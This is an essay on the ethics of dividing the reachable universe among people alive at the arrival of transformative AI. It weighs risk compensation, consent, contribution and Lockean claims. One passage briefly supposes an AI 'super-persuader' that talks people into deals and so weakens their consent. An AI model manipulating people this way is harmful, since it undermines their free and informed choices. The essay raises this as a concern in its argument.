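# Do the people alive when transformative AI arrives have a prior claim to the universe?

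## The reachable universe and the people who might claim it

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that life from Earth could ever reach and use. Almost all of it lies in other galaxies, so for most of history the question of who should have it had no practical importance. Artificial intelligence may change that. The transition is the period in which AI comes to do nearly all work and research better than humans, and so makes large-scale settlement of space possible. The humans alive at that time ("living people") may have to decide who gets the galaxies. Future people, meaning all persons who come into existence afterwards, will have no say in the decision. Many of them may be digital minds, which are persons or other sentient beings that run on computers. The dispute is over whether living people have a priority claim, meaning a claim to more of the endowment than an equal share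 with future people would give them.

### How much there is to divide

The reachable universe has an edge because space is expanding. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates where that edge lies under the standard cosmological model, in which a constant "dark energy" makes the expansion accelerate. Gravity holds galaxies and clusters of galaxies together, but the distances between clusters keep growing, and in the long run they double about every 12 billion years. Light leaving Earth today will therefore pass galaxies less and less often, and it will never reach those that are now beyond a certain distance.

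Ord measures that limit in comoving distance, which factors out the expansion so that each galaxy keeps a roughly fixed position. Given unlimited time, light that left here at the Big Bang could reach galaxies that are now up to 62.9 billion light years away. It has covered 46.4 billion light years of that distance in the 13.8 billion years since, so a signal that leaves now can travel at most 16.5 billion light years, and no spacecraft can go farther. Ord calls the sphere within that distance the affectable universe. It contains less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe.

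Ord calculates the number of galaxies in the sphere from an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic mega-light-year (a cube one million light years on each side). The sphere holds about 19 trillion such cubes, which gives roughly 17 billion galaxies. Ord's own calculation comes to 17.5 billion, and he rounds it to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. He puts the number of stars between 10²¹ and 10²³.

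Some estimates are smaller. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay about humanity's prospects alongside more capable AI, gives about 4 billion reachable galaxies, citing a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. Different assumptions about travel and galaxy density could explain the gap without any disagreement about cosmology. Ord's 20 billion assumes travel at the speed of light. Craft that average a fraction *f* of light speed get *f* times as far and reach *f*³ times as many galaxies, so the count falls to about 4 billion at 60% of light speed and 20 million at 10%. The expansion of space also slows any craft that does not re-accelerate on the way. Ord estimates that this can cut the distance by up to half, which would reduce the count to an eighth. Estimates of galaxy density also depend on how many small, faint galaxies astronomers believe they have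 missed. Including these raises the count but adds little to the total resources available to share.

Not everything within reach is usable. Some 98% of the matter is either dark matter or plasma spread so thinly between galaxies that a civilisation might never manage to exploit it. Other civilisations may already hold part of the region. Ord also warns that the standard cosmological model is not settled, and that a different kind of dark energy could move the edge of the reachable region or remove it.

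Subject to those cautions, dividing 20 billion galaxies among about 8.2 billion people gives each person roughly 2.4 galaxies. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, a common estimate for the Milky Way, that is about 240 billion stars each. Under Ord's range for the total number of stars, each share would be anywhere from 120 billion to 12 trillion stars. With the lower count of 4 billion galaxies, each person would get about half a galaxy. If humanity never left the Milky Way, each person would get about a dozen stars.

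*If the stars were given out today*, a short online calculation, divides Ord's 20 billion galaxies in proportion to present wealth rather than equally per person. Each US dollar of wealth would get its owner 4.4 million stars. People with less than $10,000 would get about 3% of a Milky Way each on average, while those with more than $50 billion would get around five million Milky Ways each.

All these figures leave out future people. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposes that an average star could sustain about 10 billion biological humans. That means 10²¹ stars could sustain 10³¹ people at any one time. An equal share would be one ten-billionth of a star, and even less if successive generations were counted. Digital minds would shrink the share much further, since Bostrom's estimates of computing power imply room for some 10²⁵ of them around a single star. A living person's share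 could therefore range from a couple of galaxies to a negligible fraction of a star, depending on who has a claim.

Delay, by contrast, hardly affects the total. The edge of the reachable universe closes in by about one light year per year, putting about three more galaxies out of reach each year. That is an enormous loss in absolute terms, but only about one part in 5 billion of the whole. Waiting a million years would forfeit 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a hundred million years would forfeit 2%. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion. If humanity spent a decade arguing about who should own what, it would lose about thirty galaxies out of 20 billion.

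### Who counts as alive at the transition

Waiting shrinks the endowment very little, but it changes who can claim it, because people die in the meantime. Bostrom points out that someone whose moral view puts the interests of existing people first has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone against the risk that people now alive will die of old age before the benefits arrive.

The transition to transformative AI may take decades, which makes it unclear who counts as alive when it arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2040 in July 2026, and Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes its timetable. AI systems at the level of top human geniuses become capable of most white-collar jobs in the 2030s, and superintelligence follows in 2040. Alexander adds that if the AI systems judge it necessary to wait until 2100, people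 should let them. On the 2040 timetable, a rule that counts the people alive when the transition begins may include a woman who dies in 2036 but would exclude a boy born in 2038. A rule that counts those alive when it ends would include the boy but not the woman. Counting everyone alive at any point during the transition would include both, and could include several generations if it ended late enough.

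Any of these rules will seem harsh on people who narrowly miss the cut-off. An engineer who dies a year before it may have run much the same risks as a colleague who lives to see the technology, and done more to build it.

Children raise a further difficulty because, as Bostrom observes, any action with large effects on the future also changes which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which people are born. If governments and companies had handled the transition differently, someone else would probably have been born instead of the boy born in 2038. Bostrom treats fetuses and fertilised eggs as an exception. He does not yet count them as persons, but they may become persons, and present actions may affect their lives.

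People in cryonic storage might also have a claim. Cryonics firms keep bodies or brains at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that later technology can restore them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* mentions the practice as an option for anyone who wants AI quickly in order to escape death, and two commenters under the essay disagree about whether the revived person would be the same one. One thinks a superintelligence could infer a mind from the positions of molecules in the frozen brain, which would give the patient a fair case for being counted among the living. The other expects the result to be more like a twin who shares the dead person's memories, in which case whoever wakes up is a new person and belongs with the future people.

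Uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, poses the same problem and also makes it possible to copy people. A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 essay on the division of space resources, points out that giving every claimant an equal share would encourage people to copy themselves. The essay's author replies that all clones of one entity could count as a single claimant. That would keep copies from adding claimants to a list drawn up at the transition, though it seems less fair once the copies have led separate lives for a thousand years. AI systems already running at the transition fit neither group, since they are not human and do not come into existence afterwards. Whether any of them is a person is a separate dispute.

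### How strong a claim could be

People who think the living deserve the universe may mean any of five things. The most modest is a guaranteed minimum, which gives each living person enough for a life of some stated quality, whatever happens to the remaining resources. Compensation depends on how much a person has lost, and the claim ends once they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been. An equal share with everyone who ever lives amounts to less than a ten-billionth of a star per person, on Bostrom's figures for biological humans. Priority is anything above that equal share. The most extreme claim is exclusive ownership, under which living people hold the entire endowment and future people get only what the owners choose to give, sell or bequeath.

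These claims can't be neatly ordered by size. A guaranteed minimum of one star per person would take about 8 billion stars, less than a tenth of the Milky Way, but it would give each recipient ten billion times the equal share, which is priority by definition. Some people may therefore defend an allocation as a modest minimum while others attack it as greedy priority, so it helps to ask how many stars a proposal involves.

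The claims also rest on different reasons, so an argument that supports one may not support another. If AI developers owe living people damages for endangering them, it does not follow that anyone owes those people a galaxy, much less that future people must go without.

### Owning galaxies and deciding what happens to them

Ownership usually includes the rights to enjoy a thing, keep others away from it, and sell it or leave it to one's heirs. Authority over its use can be separated from these other rights. A guardian manages a child's inheritance without owning it, and some companies issue shares that pay full dividends but carry few votes.

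Living people cannot avoid having some of that authority. *Space governance*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which small self-replicating probes, all launched within a short period, settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. Whoever runs the launches could determine which values and institutions the probes carry, and that choice might be very hard to reverse. The profile lists the allocation of property and the instructions for automated spacecraft as separate questions, which seems right. Future people cannot vote on a launch that takes place before they exist, so someone has to decide on their behalf, but having to make that decision does not give anyone ownership of the places the probes settle.

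A person could also own a galaxy without having the right to do whatever they like in it. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the consequences of advanced AI, proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short universal code. The code would protect property and forbid anyone to destroy the universe or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Forethought leaves open what mixture of democracy, markets and AI advice should govern the use of resources beyond that.

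### From philosophy papers to policy scenarios

For a long time, only a few specialists studied these questions. Bostrom's paper appeared in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*, and 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than five people were researching space governance with the very long term in view. Since 2025 the subject has moved closer to policy, mainly because the transition to transformative AI looks nearer. If Alexander is right that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could come in the late 2020s or early 2030s, most of the people who would divide the endowment are already alive.

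Claims to space also involve power on Earth. *How to make the future better*, an essay on preparing for advanced AI, argues that space governance matters partly because someone could grab unowned resources within the solar system, and the same passage raises the concern that a single country could become dominant. The law offers little guidance. The main treaty on outer space dates from 1967, and the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since written rules that favour private claims.

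Meanwhile, some commentators had begun to imagine today's shareholders owning galaxies. *On owning galaxies* rejects this idea, arguing that the coming changes will sweep away all existing structures. One reply in the discussion of *On owning galaxies* defends the idea as a possibility, arguing that if AI systems keep following their developers' specifications and the law, money and property might survive simply because nobody has time to replace them. Neither side has much evidence, because there is no precedent. By July 2026 the AI 2040 plan included a discussion of how to auction galaxies, which, according to Alexander, its authors kept out of the main text for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington.

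Advocates of priority for the living give three arguments. The first is that AI developers expose everyone alive to a risk that most of them did not choose and are not compensated for, so those who bear it should share in the gains. The second is that living people built the technology that opens up the universe, through their work, their taxes and the writing that AI systems learned from. The third is that the reachable universe has no owner, so those who exist before the other claimants may take possession of it. This third argument is the most vulnerable to temporal neutrality, the principle that when someone lives makes no difference in itself to how much their interests count. The first two rest on what people have undergone or done. The argument from risk applies to more people than the argument from contribution, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill those who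 had no part in building AI.

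## Claims from bearing the risk of the transition

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people outside the activity that causes it, such as factory smoke drifting over neighbours' houses. A risk externality is a risk that AI developers impose on people who neither chose it nor are compensated for it, and for advanced AI that includes almost everyone alive. Even if bearing the risk entitles them to part of the gains, it is far from clear how large their share should be.

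### The original argument

Bostrom gave an early version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a project to build superintelligence endangers everybody, including people who have not consented, so fairness requires at least that everybody get a share of the benefits. He added a practical reason: rival teams have less reason to race if everyone stands to benefit whoever wins. The same chapter proposes a "common good principle", which *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, reproduces. It holds that people should build superintelligence only for "the benefit of all of humanity" and in line with ethical ideals that many people share. The principle does not favour the people alive at the time.

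Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give a fuller version in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), first drafted in 2016. They ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should shift a person's policy views, whatever those views were to begin with, and so avoid defending any single moral theory. They compare the result to a vector field, a map with an arrow at every point.

Their section on allocation names four such circumstances: risk externalities, the chance that wealth and power will become concentrated or change hands, present ignorance about who will build the technology, and the enormous size of the gains. From the last of these, they argue separately that a small part of the gains could satisfy many satiable values. The argument from risk starts from the premise that the transition carries some danger of human extinction, which everyone faces whether or not they take part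 or consent. Their example is a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who shares that danger although she has never heard of artificial intelligence. They conclude that norms of fairness entitle her to "some commensurate portion of the benefits" if the transition succeeds. Anyone who accepts those norms should want AI development to compensate, or share benefits with, everyone it puts at risk.

The conclusion applies only to people who give some weight to fairness. As summarized at the end of the section, it is only that everyone alive at the transition should get "some share of the benefit". The word "commensurate" is hard to interpret. If the girl's share of the benefits should match her share of the risk, which is one part in 8.2 billion, she could ask for that fraction of the endowment, or about 2.4 galaxies on Ord's count. If it should match what she stood to lose, she could ask for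 something worth a few decades of life.

Bostrom and colleagues also generalise the argument into a Risk Compensation Principle, which tends to support the smaller figure. They urge policymakers to consider compensating people for "the probabilistic harm they incur" from someone else's activities, especially where nobody could pay full damages afterwards, for example because the victim is dead. Extinction is the extreme case. It would leave no claimants, courts or defendants, so any payment has to come before the gamble or after it has succeeded.

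People can reject all this and still think that everyone should benefit from AI. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend a universal claim to benefit materially from advanced technology on five grounds: human rights, beneficence, the accident of where a person is born, the shared growth of knowledge and global economic justice. They do not include bearing risk among these grounds, and they treat the control of risks as a separate matter. Anyone who argues from risk has to show that exposure to danger adds something to these grounds, and how much.

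### What would make the gamble fair

People endangered by AI could appeal to either of two principles. Under the compensation principle, they would receive enough that the gamble leaves them no worse off in expectation. Under the residual-claimant principle, which is based on the position of shareholders in a company, whoever bears the loss would receive all of the surplus, which can be billions of galaxies more than compensation would require.

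Compensation is the easier one to calculate. Suppose a man of 45 would have 40 good years ahead of him without the transition, and the transition has a probability *p* of killing him at once. If he survives, he gets *x* years, so the transition gives him an expected (1 − *p*) × *x* years. The gamble is fair to him if that is at least 40, which means that *x* must be at least 40/(1 − *p*).

The answer depends on *p*, and experts disagree widely about it. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures* puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%. That leaves less than 20% for existential catastrophes of every kind, including some that kill nobody, so the implied chance of extinction through AI must be lower still. A *p* of 10% is therefore a reasonable middle value, 20% is high, and 50% is very pessimistic. At the other extreme, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives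 under 0.001% per century as an example of negligible existential risk.

| Chance that the transition kills him | Good years he needs if it succeeds | Gain over his original 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 40.0004 | about 3.5 hours |
| 10% | 44.4 | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 50 | 10 years |
| 50% | 80 | 40 years |
| 99% | 4,000 | 3,960 years |

These amounts are small compared with a galaxy. Suppose that all 8.2 billion living people had 40 good years left and faced a 50% chance of death. To make up for the risk, each would need 80 years of life if the transition succeeded. On Bostrom's estimate of 10 billion biological humans per star, one star could support all of them at once, and they would need it for 80 of the billions of years it shines. Bostrom and colleagues put the number of reachable stars at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, well below Ord's range, and the number of biological lives those stars could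 support at about 10³⁵, which is at least 10¹⁵ lives per star. On these figures, compensating everyone alive would take less than a hundred-thousandth of one star, or less than one part in 10¹⁶ of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way. Even at a 99% chance of death, it would take less than a thousandth of a star.

The formula favours the developers by assuming that the man would have had only 40 more years without the gamble. If his generation had waited for a safer version of the technology, he might have survived to see it and lived far longer. (Bostrom (2026) weighs prospects of this kind in a model of when to launch superintelligence.) Suppose that waiting would have given him an even chance of 40 more years or 10,000. His expected lifespan without the gamble rises to 5,020 years, and at a *p* of 10% he needs 5,578 years if the gamble succeeds. His claim is then very much larger, but meeting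 it for everyone alive would still use less than a thousandth of a star.

The formula also counts every year as equally valuable. If later years matter less to him than earlier ones, he needs more of them. For example, if the value of a life rises with the square root of its length, he needs 40/(1 − *p*)² years, which is 49.4 years when *p* is 10% and 160 years when it is 50%. The problem is more serious if the value of a longer life has a ceiling, as it may. If no future, however long and luxurious, could be worth more than one and a half times what he already has, then no compensation makes a gamble fair once *p* exceeds one third. He could reasonably say that developers should not have taken the risk at all. But giving him a galaxy would not help either, because he would reach the ceiling long before he had used it.

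Some people will object that years of life are the wrong measure, but *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* supports that measure. It claims that the number of years a person could live rises almost in proportion to the resources they control, and that even the owner of a single galaxy would live for an extremely long time. A stronger objection is that extinction would take more from a man than his own years, because it would also kill his children and end everything he hoped humanity would become. But the calculation already counts his children's own claims. And it would be odd to compensate him for the risk that future people would never exist by giving him the resources they would have lived on.

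### Why investors keep the surplus

Compensation, then, cannot justify giving living people the whole endowment, and a risk-based defense of that conclusion needs the residual-claimant principle. When a company winds up, it pays its workers, its lenders and the tax authorities, and the shareholders divide whatever remains. They may lose all the money they put in, but they keep any surplus, however large it is and however little they invested. Living people look somewhat similar, since they would lose everything if the transition failed, so perhaps they should keep everything that is left over if it succeeds.

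Shareholders get the surplus because they bought a right to it, not merely because they bear a risk, so the resemblance is weaker than it looks. An investor gives a company $1,000, knowing she may lose it all, in return for a share of whatever is left. Many other people may lose from the same venture without gaining that right. A bank that could lose its entire loan earns only interest. A family living beside a chemical plant may die if it explodes, but nobody thinks they own the plant's profits, though a court might award them damages.

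Investors also tend to ask for something much closer to compensation than to a claim on everything. Before buying a share, they want an expected return high enough to make up for the chance of loss, so a riskier company has to offer a higher one. If the company then does a hundred times better than expected, they get the extra because their contract gives it to them. Living people have signed no such contract. The usual economic reason for giving shareholders the surplus doesn't apply to them either. Shareholders choose the directors, so a share in the profits gives them a reason to make sure the company is well run. The girl in Azerbaijan doesn't choose any laboratory's directors, so promising her a galaxy would not make laboratories more careful, though requiring them to pay her might.

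A defender of the residual claim could reply that the lack of consent makes the claim stronger. In English law, and in legal systems descended from it, a trustee who takes trust money and buys shares that rise in value cannot keep the profit. The beneficiaries can usually claim the shares, even though they never chose to invest. On this argument, developers have risked the lives of living people without asking them, so the gains should go to those people.

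This seems to me the best case that anyone could make for the residual claim, but it proves less than its defenders need.

Under the rule about trustees, a wrongdoer must give up his profits, but his victims cannot take property from third parties. Suppose a man steals a boat and finds an uninhabited island with room for millions of people. The boat's owner can demand the boat, a fee for its use and perhaps any land the thief has fenced off. It is hard to see why the owner should also get the rest of the island and the right to turn away everyone who arrives later. Likewise, future people did not risk anyone's life, and the galaxies were there before the gamble began.

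The investors who did consent have a contract that other living people lack, but they also helped to create the danger. A commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a proposal under which AI companies could sell shares to the public, objects to a huge windfall for the small group of people who stand to gain from those companies, arguing that this group has made an existential catastrophe more likely.

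### Who should pay

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 international experts, describes a gap between the people AI endangers and the people responsible for preventing the harm. The experts consider the public the most vulnerable but assign primary responsibility for nearly all the risks to the leading developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study notes that the same gap exists in aviation and medicine, where mandatory standards, enforcement and liability help to bridge it, but comparable arrangements for AI are new or missing.

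The obvious debtors are therefore the companies that build the technology and the governments that let them. Collecting from them would be difficult. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that where the harms of AI are complex and diffuse, it may be hard to hold any one company strictly liable. Developers also could not afford to pay in advance. If a life is worth $1 million, a low figure by the standards of rich countries, compensation for a 10% chance of death would be $100,000 per person, or $820 trillion for 8.2 billion people. Bostrom and colleagues put world output in 2017 at $81 trillion. The money would have to come out of the gains from AI, so living people would be relying on a promise of later payment. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 28* expects everyone to favour sharing until somebody gains an advantage, after which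 that party is unlikely to share, particularly with rivals.

If the gains include galaxies, compensating living people from them takes something that future people might have used. Future people can object that they endangered nobody. The reply is that they benefit from a venture with unpaid debts, and heirs ordinarily receive an estate only after its creditors. This reply seems fair when the claim is only for compensation, since the sums are so small. It also reverses the roles that the residual-claimant principle gives the two groups. Living people become creditors, who receive a fixed amount first and have no further claim, and future people receive what remains.

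Not every living person is owed compensation for bearing the risk. An engineer who knowingly builds a dangerous system faces the same risk of death as a girl in Azerbaijan, but he chose that risk and is partly responsible for hers. Bostrom and colleagues would give something to every human alive at the transition, including him. A stricter version of their argument would exclude him, or subtract what he owes others from his claim. The AI 2040 plan suggests extra shares for people who behaved altruistically, but these need a different justification, since altruists face no more danger than anyone else.

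### Who else bore the risk

The argument assumes that only living people have something to lose. But extinction would also prevent every future person from existing, and by Bostrom and colleagues' figures there could be more than 10²⁵ of them for each person now alive. If missing out on existence counts as a loss, almost all of the potential loss falls on future people, and under the residual-claimant principle they would be entitled to almost all of the endowment.

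Defenders of the living can answer that a person who never exists loses nothing, because nobody suffers the loss. This relies on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone. The answer is plausible for extinction, and it supports the claim to compensation by explaining why nobody needs to compensate the unborn for the risk of never being born. But because the answer depends on the person-affecting view, the residual claim cannot rest on risk alone. Someone who rejects that view will count the same risk and reach the opposite conclusion.

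The transition could also fail without causing extinction. It might leave a permanent tyranny, or vast numbers of digital minds in misery, and those living under such conditions would be victims. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* makes the general point that AI could harm future generations, who cannot penalise companies or stop them. Bostrom and colleagues' wording allows for such victims, since their universal benefit goes to everybody alive at the transition "or who could be negatively affected by it". But compensating them is difficult because the transition's outcome will affect who gets born. Those who would have suffered under the tyranny are mostly different people from those who will live if things go well, so paying the second group does not compensate the first. By contrast, a living person who might die in a failed transition can collect after a successful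 one. This is a reason to treat the living differently, but it justifies only the amount that compensates them for that risk.

If bearing a risk of catastrophe gives people a claim on the universe, earlier generations are hard to exclude. Everyone alive during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 faced some chance of dying in a nuclear war, and very few of them had any say in the matter. A woman who lived through the crisis and died in 1990 therefore seems to have a claim too. She cannot benefit from it, but her death does not explain why it would be weaker than the claim of someone born in 1991 who lives through the arrival of transformative AI.

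One reply is that governments built nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to settling the galaxies, so the people they endangered have a complaint against those governments but no claim to the proceeds of AI. This works for compensation, where each claim concerns a particular risk and whoever imposed it. It works less well for the residual claim, which says that living people own the future because they risked their lives on the path that led to it. Many earlier people were on the same path, since there would have been no AI companies if a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962. A defender could limit the claim to risks taken during the transition itself, but would then need a reason for choosing that period, and the amount of danger people faced does not provide one.

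Age creates a different problem among the living, because the formula multiplies the years a person has left. If the chance of death, *p*, is 10%, an old woman with five good years left needs 5.6 years if the transition succeeds, a gain of less than seven months. A child with 70 good years left needs 77.8, a gain of almost eight years. The child's gain is fourteen times as large for the same chance of death. The very old may even welcome the gamble. Bostrom and colleagues observe that someone who cares little about life in the distant future might prefer to put off superintelligence until they are near death, when they would have little to lose.

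Paying people according to the years of life they stand to lose seems reasonable for insurance but rather ugly as a principle of justice. It would also pay the least, for the same risk, to people whose life expectancy poverty has already reduced. According to Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, and extreme poverty brings chronic hunger and ill health.

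There are two ways to justify equal compensation. One is to say that everyone has the same right not to be endangered, so the wrong, and therefore the compensation, is the same at any age. The other is to give everyone the largest amount that anyone could claim. A newborn with 80 good years ahead would need 160 at a *p* of 50%. One star could supply 160 years to all 8.2 billion living people with room to spare, so resources would not be scarce enough to require calculating each person's claim exactly.

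### Whether payment can replace consent

The formula gives the compensation that would make a gamble fair, but fair compensation does not give anyone permission to impose the gamble. A surgeon who takes a sleeping man's kidney without asking wrongs him, however large a cheque the surgeon leaves. Bostrom and colleagues stress that many acts which would be wrong without a person's consent are unobjectionable with it. They also warn that AI might weaken consent if developers built a "super-persuader" able to talk almost anyone into almost any deal. If such a machine campaigned before a referendum on superintelligence, the result would be weak evidence that voters had meaningfully consented.

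Unanimous consent is impossible in practice because each of 8.2 billion people would have a veto. Societies permit some risks without it. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and aircraft occasionally crash into houses, but the chances are small and most people gain from living in a society with cars and planes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly argues that the benefits of AI could justify its risks if the risks were negligible, but that they are currently much too high. It rejects the comparison between AI and a new drug because a drug's side effects stay local.

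At the level of risk that the *Overview* would accept, where running the risk is most clearly permissible, the man with 40 years left needs only about three and a half hours of extra life as compensation. At a risk of 10% or 50% he needs years or decades, but it is very doubtful that anyone may run that much risk without asking him, and doing so may well be wrong even if he is compensated.

Supporters of rapid development can reply that if the technology is not built, people will also die, of diseases that AI might have cured, and that they did not consent to that either. The reply has some force when *p* is small. But its supporters have to address the difference between failing to rescue people and putting them in danger, which most moral codes and legal systems treat as important. They also have to assume that stopping altogether is the only alternative, when developers could go more slowly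 and reduce *p* first.

A related defence is that the benefits of AI, added up across everyone, outweigh the harms. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper on the international obligation to regulate AI, describes critics of regulation who say that AI's concrete benefits outweigh a remote and speculative danger. The total can be positive even if a few shareholders get all the benefits while everyone shares the danger. The compensation principle improves on this by requiring that the people at risk actually receive some of the gains. The same paper notes that Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose work the critics cite, accepts a large margin of safety when nobody can put a probability on a potential catastrophe. An unknown *p* hardly matters for compensation, because even the payment for a 99% risk is affordable after a success, but it matters a great deal for permission, since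 nobody can say that the danger is small enough to impose.

Bostrom and colleagues caution, however, that making innovators pay for every risk they create, without also rewarding them for the benefits they bring to others, could discourage useful experiments and produce worse incentives than doing neither. This worry is sensible for a new medicine or battery, but it carries less weight for a technology that might kill everyone, because discouraging some experiments is part of the purpose of charging for that risk.

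If imposing the risk was wrong, living people may deserve more than the formula gives them. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to punish reckless conduct and deter it. A large multiple would make little difference to the endowment, since giving everyone alive a thousand times the compensation for a 50% risk would still take less than a hundredth of a star. But punishment should fall on the people who imposed the risk. The heirs-and-creditors argument can justify taking a tiny fraction of a star from someone born in the year 3000 to settle an old debt, but not punishing her for the recklessness of a company that closed centuries before her birth.

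## Claims from building the technology or being first

Compensation for risk would give living people only a small share of the endowment. They might claim much more on the grounds that they built the technology that opens up the universe, or that they will be the first to take possession of it. Both arguments extend ordinary ideas about property. Most people think that a farmer owns the wheat she grows and that anyone who picks up a shell on an empty beach may keep it, but it is less clear what either idea implies about who owns a galaxy.

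### What the builders of AI deserve

According to the argument from contribution, people deserve what their work and money produce. If that includes access to the galaxies, perhaps the galaxies should go to the engineers, investors and taxpayers who made that access possible.

Most living people, however, have contributed very little to building AI. A rice farmer in Bangladesh may never have written anything that an AI system learned from, or paid tax to a government that funds AI research. If shares were based on contribution, she would get almost nothing, and a small number of engineers and investors would get nearly everything. Those few would have priority over everyone else, including most people alive at the time.

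Many of the dead contributed far more to AI than most people alive today. Alan Turing, who described a universal computing machine in 1936, died in 1954, and AI systems learned to write partly from centuries of books. A defender of the living might answer that the dead can't own anything, so their share passes to those who come after them, but that includes future people too. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (Steiner and Vallentyne, 2009) assumes that dead people have no rights and concludes that whatever a person still owns at death joins a common pool, to which everyone has an equal claim. If the same applies to ideas, someone born in 2000 has no stronger claim to Turing's work than someone born in 3000.

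How much living people have added also depends on what would have happened without them. If nobody now alive had worked on AI, later generations would probably have developed it. Suppose living people bring the transition forward by a century. At Ord's rate of three galaxies lost a year, they would save about 300 galaxies. Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, that is about 3,700 stars each. Living people would still have a priority claim, but only to one part in 70 million of the endowment, and the rest would be left to future people.

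People who make the transition safer may add much more than those who hasten it, since cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 200 million galaxies in expectation. But this doesn't single out the living either, because some of the people who reduced the risk of extinction are dead. By most accounts, Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who died in 1998, refused to approve the firing of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis. AI companies also have a weak claim to a reward for safety, because a company that reduces the risk from its own product from 20% to 10% has only halved a danger it created.

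A person who deserves full credit for a tool does not therefore deserve everything the tool can reach. A shipbuilder owns the ship but not the continent it sails to. Steiner and Vallentyne distinguish artifacts, which people make, from natural resources, which no one made. People who own everything that goes into an artifact also own the artifact. AI systems and probes are artifacts, but galaxies are natural resources.

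The economist Israel Kirzner rejects this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism*, he holds that people who discover a resource actually create it, and so are entitled to it. This has some force when a prospector finds oil that nobody suspected was there, since the oil was no use to anyone until she found it. It is much weaker for galaxies, which astronomers have been cataloguing for generations. People lack a way to reach them, but someone who provides transport is usually paid for the trip, not given ownership of the destination.

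### Shares in AI companies

In practice, the profits from AI go to whoever owns the companies, whether or not the owners deserve them. Bostrom describes a version of this arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. One or more companies would develop AI under government regulation and sell shares to individuals, funds and governments around the world. Shareholders would receive profits in proportion to their holdings, but some shares could carry more votes than others. In one illustration, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while founders and other key parties might hold shares with 1,000.

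Bostrom's reasons for the model are practical. Property law already exists, and it may be more reliable than an institution invented for the purpose. Powerful people who hold shares have less reason to support a government seizure of the company, and rival countries that can invest have a little less reason to race. He does not argue that shareholders deserve their returns. Someone who bought shares last week with inherited money would receive as much per share as a founder who had worked on the technology for twenty years.

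Bostrom does argue that wide share ownership is fairer than some alternatives. If the United States nationalised AI development, 95.8% of the world's people would have no stake in it. He puts the Gini coefficient of that arrangement at about 0.96, compared with perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership. The coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Wide share ownership would therefore still be extremely unequal, and people too poor to buy shares would depend on governments or charities to buy some for them.

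Bostrom mentions galaxies only briefly, observing that a person could satisfy most personal wants many times over with either "1,000 galaxies or a paltry 10 solar systems", except for wants that depend on having more than other people. If one investor ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have about ten solar systems. Bostrom offers this as a reason to think that even a tiny stake in AI might be enough, then gives reasons for doubt, including that the endowment may have other claimants.

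The open global investment model contains no rule for acquiring a star. It covers an intermediate period before full superintelligence, and Bostrom expects governance may need fundamental changes once that period ends. In a preamble to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold it with very high conviction. A share in an AI company is a claim on that company's profits, so it yields a galaxy only if the company can acquire one. Company law does not determine whether a company can acquire property in space.

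Critics doubt that the arrangement would last even on Earth. *Open Global Investment Comparisons and Criticisms* points out that investors do not have strong rights everywhere, and that China limits foreign investment. Bostrom's general reply is that he offers the model as a feasible near-term proposal, to be compared with other such proposals. That is a reasonable defence of a governance plan, but it does not support shareholders' claims to own parts of other galaxies.

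### Mixing labour with a galaxy

If nobody owns the galaxies yet, a claim to one needs an explanation of how a person could come to own it. The most influential explanation is John Locke's, from 1689. In Shrader-Frechette's summary (*Locke and Limits on Land Ownership*, 1993), a person owns her body and therefore the labour it performs. She comes to own something in the commons by mixing that labour with it, for instance by clearing and planting a field.

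Locke held that labour gives an exclusive right "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common with others", a condition that Smith (2015) quotes in *John Locke* and that philosophers call the Lockean proviso. He also held that no one may claim so much that some of it spoils. Sandefur (2010), in *Don't let the environmentalists "save" the moon, too!*, reads Locke as denying that people have any right to let land lie unused.

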